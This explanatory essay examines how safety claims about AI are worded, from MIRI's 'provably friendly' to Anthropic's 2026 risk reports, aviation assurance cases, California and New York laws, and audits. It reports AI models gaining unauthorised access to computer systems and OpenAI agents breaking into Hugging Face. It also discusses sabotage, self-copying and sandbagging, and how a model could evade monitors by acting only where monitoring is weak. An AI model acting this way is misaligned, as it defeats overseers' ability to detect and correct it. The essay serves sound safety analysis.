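Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied how to make advanced AI "friendly" to people. In MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser used cryptography to explain what "provable" can mean. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break a certain encryption system could also efficiently factor very large numbers. Cryptographers called such systems "provably secure", but nobody had proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the system became much easier to break if an attacker could trick the user into decrypting a chosen message.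 Other attackers have used a computer's error messages or power consumption, which security proofs usually leave out. The proofs can also be wrong. In 2009 researchers broke a "provably secure" signature scheme whose four-page proof contained an error.

Muehlhauser drew the same conclusion about AI. Nobody can be completely sure that a formal definition of "friendly" covers everything people care about, or that a complicated proof has no mistakes. MIRI's staff therefore tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly".

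Yudkowsky used a similar phrase in a 2008 blog post without explaining it, but he had given a clearer account in 2005. He argued then that a proof is valuable even though it isn't certain, because if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten. In most other long arguments, each step adds its own chance of error.

Muehlhauser made one claim with certainty, about AI that improves itself: "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." No theorem supports this. Some other autonomous systems work without a proof. Waymo's taxis, for example, injure fewer people than human drivers do, though nobody has proved that they are safe.

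### A theorem, a promise and an aim

A word such as "guarantee" can describe a theorem. The seL4 proofs guarantee that the kernel never crashes if the hardware and the other listed assumptions hold. Jilk's objection does not apply here, because the statement specifies its conditions and "prove" correctly describes what the team did.

Writers can also use the same word to promise something about the world, for example that an AI will never hurt anyone. Self-Aware Systems' *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013) shows how easily a writer can do this unintentionally. It first calls for design methods that give "a high confidence of safety", then in the next sentence recommends mathematical proof as the best technique for "guaranteeing system safety". A reader could reasonably take the second phrase to mean that a proved system will do no harm. Jilk is right to object to such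 promises, since the proof may rest on a false assumption or a badly chosen specification.

Writers often use words like "ensure" and "guarantee" to state an aim, not to claim that they have achieved it. Yampolskiy collected dozens of definitions of the problem of controlling AI. One describes the task as "ensuring that the agents behave in alignment with human values", and another defines success as "guaranteeing that unaligned intelligences are never created". A writer can state such an aim without expecting to reach it fully, just as a hospital can aim for zero infections.

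An aim can still mislead if the public mistakes it for a promise, which is most likely when a company is selling the product. Jilk's complaint about perfect safety also applies to anyone who treats the aim as the only acceptable result. Yampolskiy comes close to doing so when he rejects partial safety where humanity's survival is at stake. But reducing the chance of extinction from one in a hundred to one in a million would be an enormous improvement, even though both would fail a standard that accepts only zero.

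### How engineers word claims about rare disasters

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long had to make safety claims without promising that disasters will never happen. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call a system "assured" if there are good reasons to believe that it will never behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so only very rarely, with "rarely" given as a number, such as once in a million uses. They welcome work that makes AI more reliable, but they don't count it as assurance unless someone can justify a limit on how often the system fails.

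The rules for commercial aircraft require that failures which would prevent a safe landing are "not anticipated to occur" during the operational life of all aircraft of a type. Engineers interpret this absolute-sounding requirement as a rate of at most about one failure in a billion hours, because a successful type may make up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each.

As with road deaths, testing alone is too slow to establish such a low rate, because it would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Engineers instead study the design until they have good reason to believe it contains no faults. If they are 95% confident of this, a system that has passed n hours of testing without failure is likely to run for another 10n hours without one. Ten thousand hours of tests can then justify the first hundred thousand hours of service, and the record from those hours helps to justify the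 next period.

This method depends on understanding how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning at present. They call proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI "speculative" and recommend putting simpler, well-understood guards, such as a gate, around AI components.

Engineers set out the reasons for trusting a system in an assurance case, which consists of claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. A safety case like Waymo's is one kind of assurance case. Suppose the top claim is that the office robot presses the red button at most once in a million deliveries. One supporting claim is that the gate replaces every "press red" command, and the evidence is a proof about the gate's code. Another is that every command passes through the gate, and the evidence is an inspection of the wiring. The argument is the reasoning that leads from these supporting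 claims to the top claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby's preferred method, Assurance 2.0, requires people to look for faults in the case. They record each doubt as a "defeater", a statement of why a claim might be false, such as "a technician may have bypassed the gate during a repair". The developers must then refute the doubt with evidence, such as an unbroken seal on the wiring, change the robot or the case, or openly accept the doubt as a remaining risk. The aim is an "indefeasible" case, one that no credible new information would overturn. Like the proofs in the MIRI example, a case can still be wrong, but readers can see which doubts the developers considered and how they answered them.

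### The argument in Anthropic's risk report

Some AI developers now publish arguments with a similar structure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the current version of the company's safety policy. A second report, published in August, runs to 186 pages and covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls "Model 2".

One of the main conclusions of Anthropic's August report is that there is a "low" risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation will tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) reconstructs the argument for this conclusion. Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned behaviour with safeguards in place. It lists eight routes to such harm, including deliberately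 poor work on safety research, hidden flaws in code, and a model copying itself to outside computers. It also rates as low the risk from other routes and the risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned.

The remaining risk comes from misalignment that arises by accident and leads to harm by one of the eight routes. Anthropic divides this into three kinds. For each, the risk is the probability that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of the harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The ratings are in words:

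| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Share that safeguards would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Anthropic has observed it, but the expected harm is low | low |
| Unknown, appearing across a wide range of inputs | very unlikely to exist | somewhat low |
| Unknown, appearing only in particular contexts | expected harm is low, with less confidence | low |

Most of these ratings depend on a separate claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the checks that Anthropic relies on. If so, Anthropic can treat the lack of evidence for dangerous misalignment as evidence that there is little of it. Support for the claim comes mainly from tests in which models were bad at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. A model that recognised the tests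 and deliberately did badly could produce the same results, although Anthropic also has some evidence from examining the models' internal workings.

The argument that safeguards would limit the harm is that a model with harmful goals would probably make many attempts, many of them where Anthropic monitors its models, so the monitoring would probably catch at least one and Anthropic would then act. If the monitoring had a 10% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it would have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50. But if the model could detect where the monitoring was weak and acted only there, the attempts would not be independent and the chance of catching any could be far lower.

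Anthropic is concerned that it may have misjudged the models' covert capabilities, and deliberate underperformance is inherently hard to detect. It acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if its judgment was wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic also became less confident that serious misalignment would be easy to notice.

Some of the evidence against the argument came from Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. AISI reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic discovered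 the three incidents only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review old test runs. The late discovery weakens the assumption that Anthropic would notice if something went wrong, though it doesn't show that the models have covert capabilities, since they hadn't needed to hide anything.

### When "very low" becomes "low"

Anthropic has rated the risk of misalignment repeatedly since Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published a trial version of this kind of argument. The definitions vary a little between documents, but the ratings are all in words:

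| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | models in use that summer | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "very low", corrected from "low" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | "low" |

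In April, Anthropic judged that the risk had risen but still rated it "very low". It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which it did not consider a significant danger at that level of capability. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a long technical document because it gave the risk as "low" while a later section gave it as "very low". The summary included no number that could have alerted readers to the mistake.

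According to Axios, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating in August. The company added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz points out that this is hard to reconcile with the report's structure. The total risk includes the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which Anthropic rates as low, and a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz is inclined to call the total "medium", but acknowledges that nobody has strictly defined these words.

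The lack of definitions matters more in an argument that multiplies ratings. If one reader takes "low" to mean one in a hundred and another one in ten thousand, the product of two "low" ratings is one in ten thousand for the first reader and one in a hundred million for the second. Both could accept every step of the argument and still disagree about whether to release the model.

In its February report, Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. This threshold measures the size of the harm, and the report includes no estimate of how likely such sabotage is.

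Anthropic has a reasonable excuse for using words instead of numbers. Nobody has counted catastrophes caused by AI, so a figure such as 0.01% would be a guess that looked like a measurement. Words at least make the guesswork obvious. But a number determines how much evidence a claim needs. Aircraft engineers know, for example, that a few thousand hours of testing cannot by themselves support a limit of one failure in a billion hours. For a claim that a risk is "very low", nobody can work out how much evidence would be enough. A developer could avoid false precision by publishing the range of its experts' estimates and their reasons for disagreeing.

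Some critics of the developers ask for more certainty than any evidence could give. In a letter to Anthropic about the three incidents, Rep. Casar's office (2026) asked whether the company could "now affirm that these three incidents are the only ones". Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs and could truthfully report what it had searched, what it had found, and how likely its method was to miss an incident, but a flat "yes" would be false if a fourth incident were later found. The letter's other questions, such as which models and what period the review covered, are more useful because their answers would show how far to trust the result.

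### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Lawmakers have also had to decide how much certainty to demand. California's bill SB 1047 would at first have required developers of the largest models to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. In August 2024, legislators amended the bill to require "reasonable care" to avoid such a risk instead.

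Neither phrase demands certainty. "Reasonable assurance" concerns what the developer can show about the model, while "reasonable care" concerns the developer's conduct. Großmann explains that negligence law judges an action by what people could have known at the time, not only by its result. A developer who took every customary precaution might therefore meet the standard of care even if nobody yet knew how to show that the model was safe. Under the earlier wording, that lack of evidence would itself have been a reason not to go ahead. However, the duty of care has the advantage that courts have applied it for generations, and they might decide that a careful developer would not release a model it couldn't assess.

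Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". The state then passed SB 53 in 2025, which relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they must report serious incidents. The law also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

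This prohibition directly addresses the kind of promise Jilk objected to, since a company that called its model "guaranteed safe" would have to defend the phrase. But it could encourage companies to be vague. A company's own records might contradict a claim that the yearly risk is below one in a million, while "very low" is much harder to disprove.

The same words may also refer to different events in the law and in companies' reports. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, provided it happens in one of several listed ways. Anthropic's February report uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves the legal definitions to separate documents. An AI-assisted attack that killed a hundred people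 could therefore be catastrophic under the law but too small to count as catastrophic in the report.

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Amendments agreed with the governor brought the act closer to California's approach, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

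The opening article of the European Union's AI Act lists "ensuring a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights among the law's aims, but the duties that follow do not require proof of safety. Providers of "high-risk" systems must reduce the remaining risk to a level that is "judged to be acceptable", and providers of the most capable general-purpose models must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. A regulator still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

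### What an audit can certify

Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor needs something definite to compare with the facts, most obviously a company's own written commitments. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks, which describe the tests and precautions the companies plan to use as their models become more capable.

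An auditor can check fairly reliably whether a company has followed such a framework. If the company promised to test, before release, whether every new model could help with biological weapons, the auditor can read the test records, compare dates and interview the staff. This resembles a financial audit, where accountants also use the phrase "reasonable assurance". They mean high but not absolute confidence that the accounts contain no serious misstatement, and they don't certify that the business will succeed.

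To certify the model's behaviour, an auditor could run more tests, but these would have the same weaknesses as the developer's, because the model might recognise them or behave differently on inputs that nobody tried. For a narrow requirement, such as that a gate must block certain commands, the auditor could check a proof and test whether the agent can bypass the gate. An annual audit could not establish that a general-purpose model will never cause a catastrophe.

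Auditors can also examine whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusions. METR did this for two parts of Anthropic's reasoning in early 2026. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are some evidence against frequent misbehaviour or large hidden abilities, but little evidence about a disaster that might happen once in many years. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the danger that AI could rapidly automate research, a problem that an audit limited to whether Anthropic had published the report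 on time would have missed.

Checking whether a company keeps its commitments also has little value if the company can change them whenever they become inconvenient. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" people seeking such weapons to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. An auditor could correctly find that the company had complied with the new wording, even though the same model might have crossed the old threshold.

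Mowshowitz accepts that there may be good reasons to revise a threshold, but he wants a much higher bar for changing one when a model is about to cross it. Auditors could help by comparing each year's commitments with the previous year's and asking the company to justify every relaxation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can already request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it did not do so for the August report.
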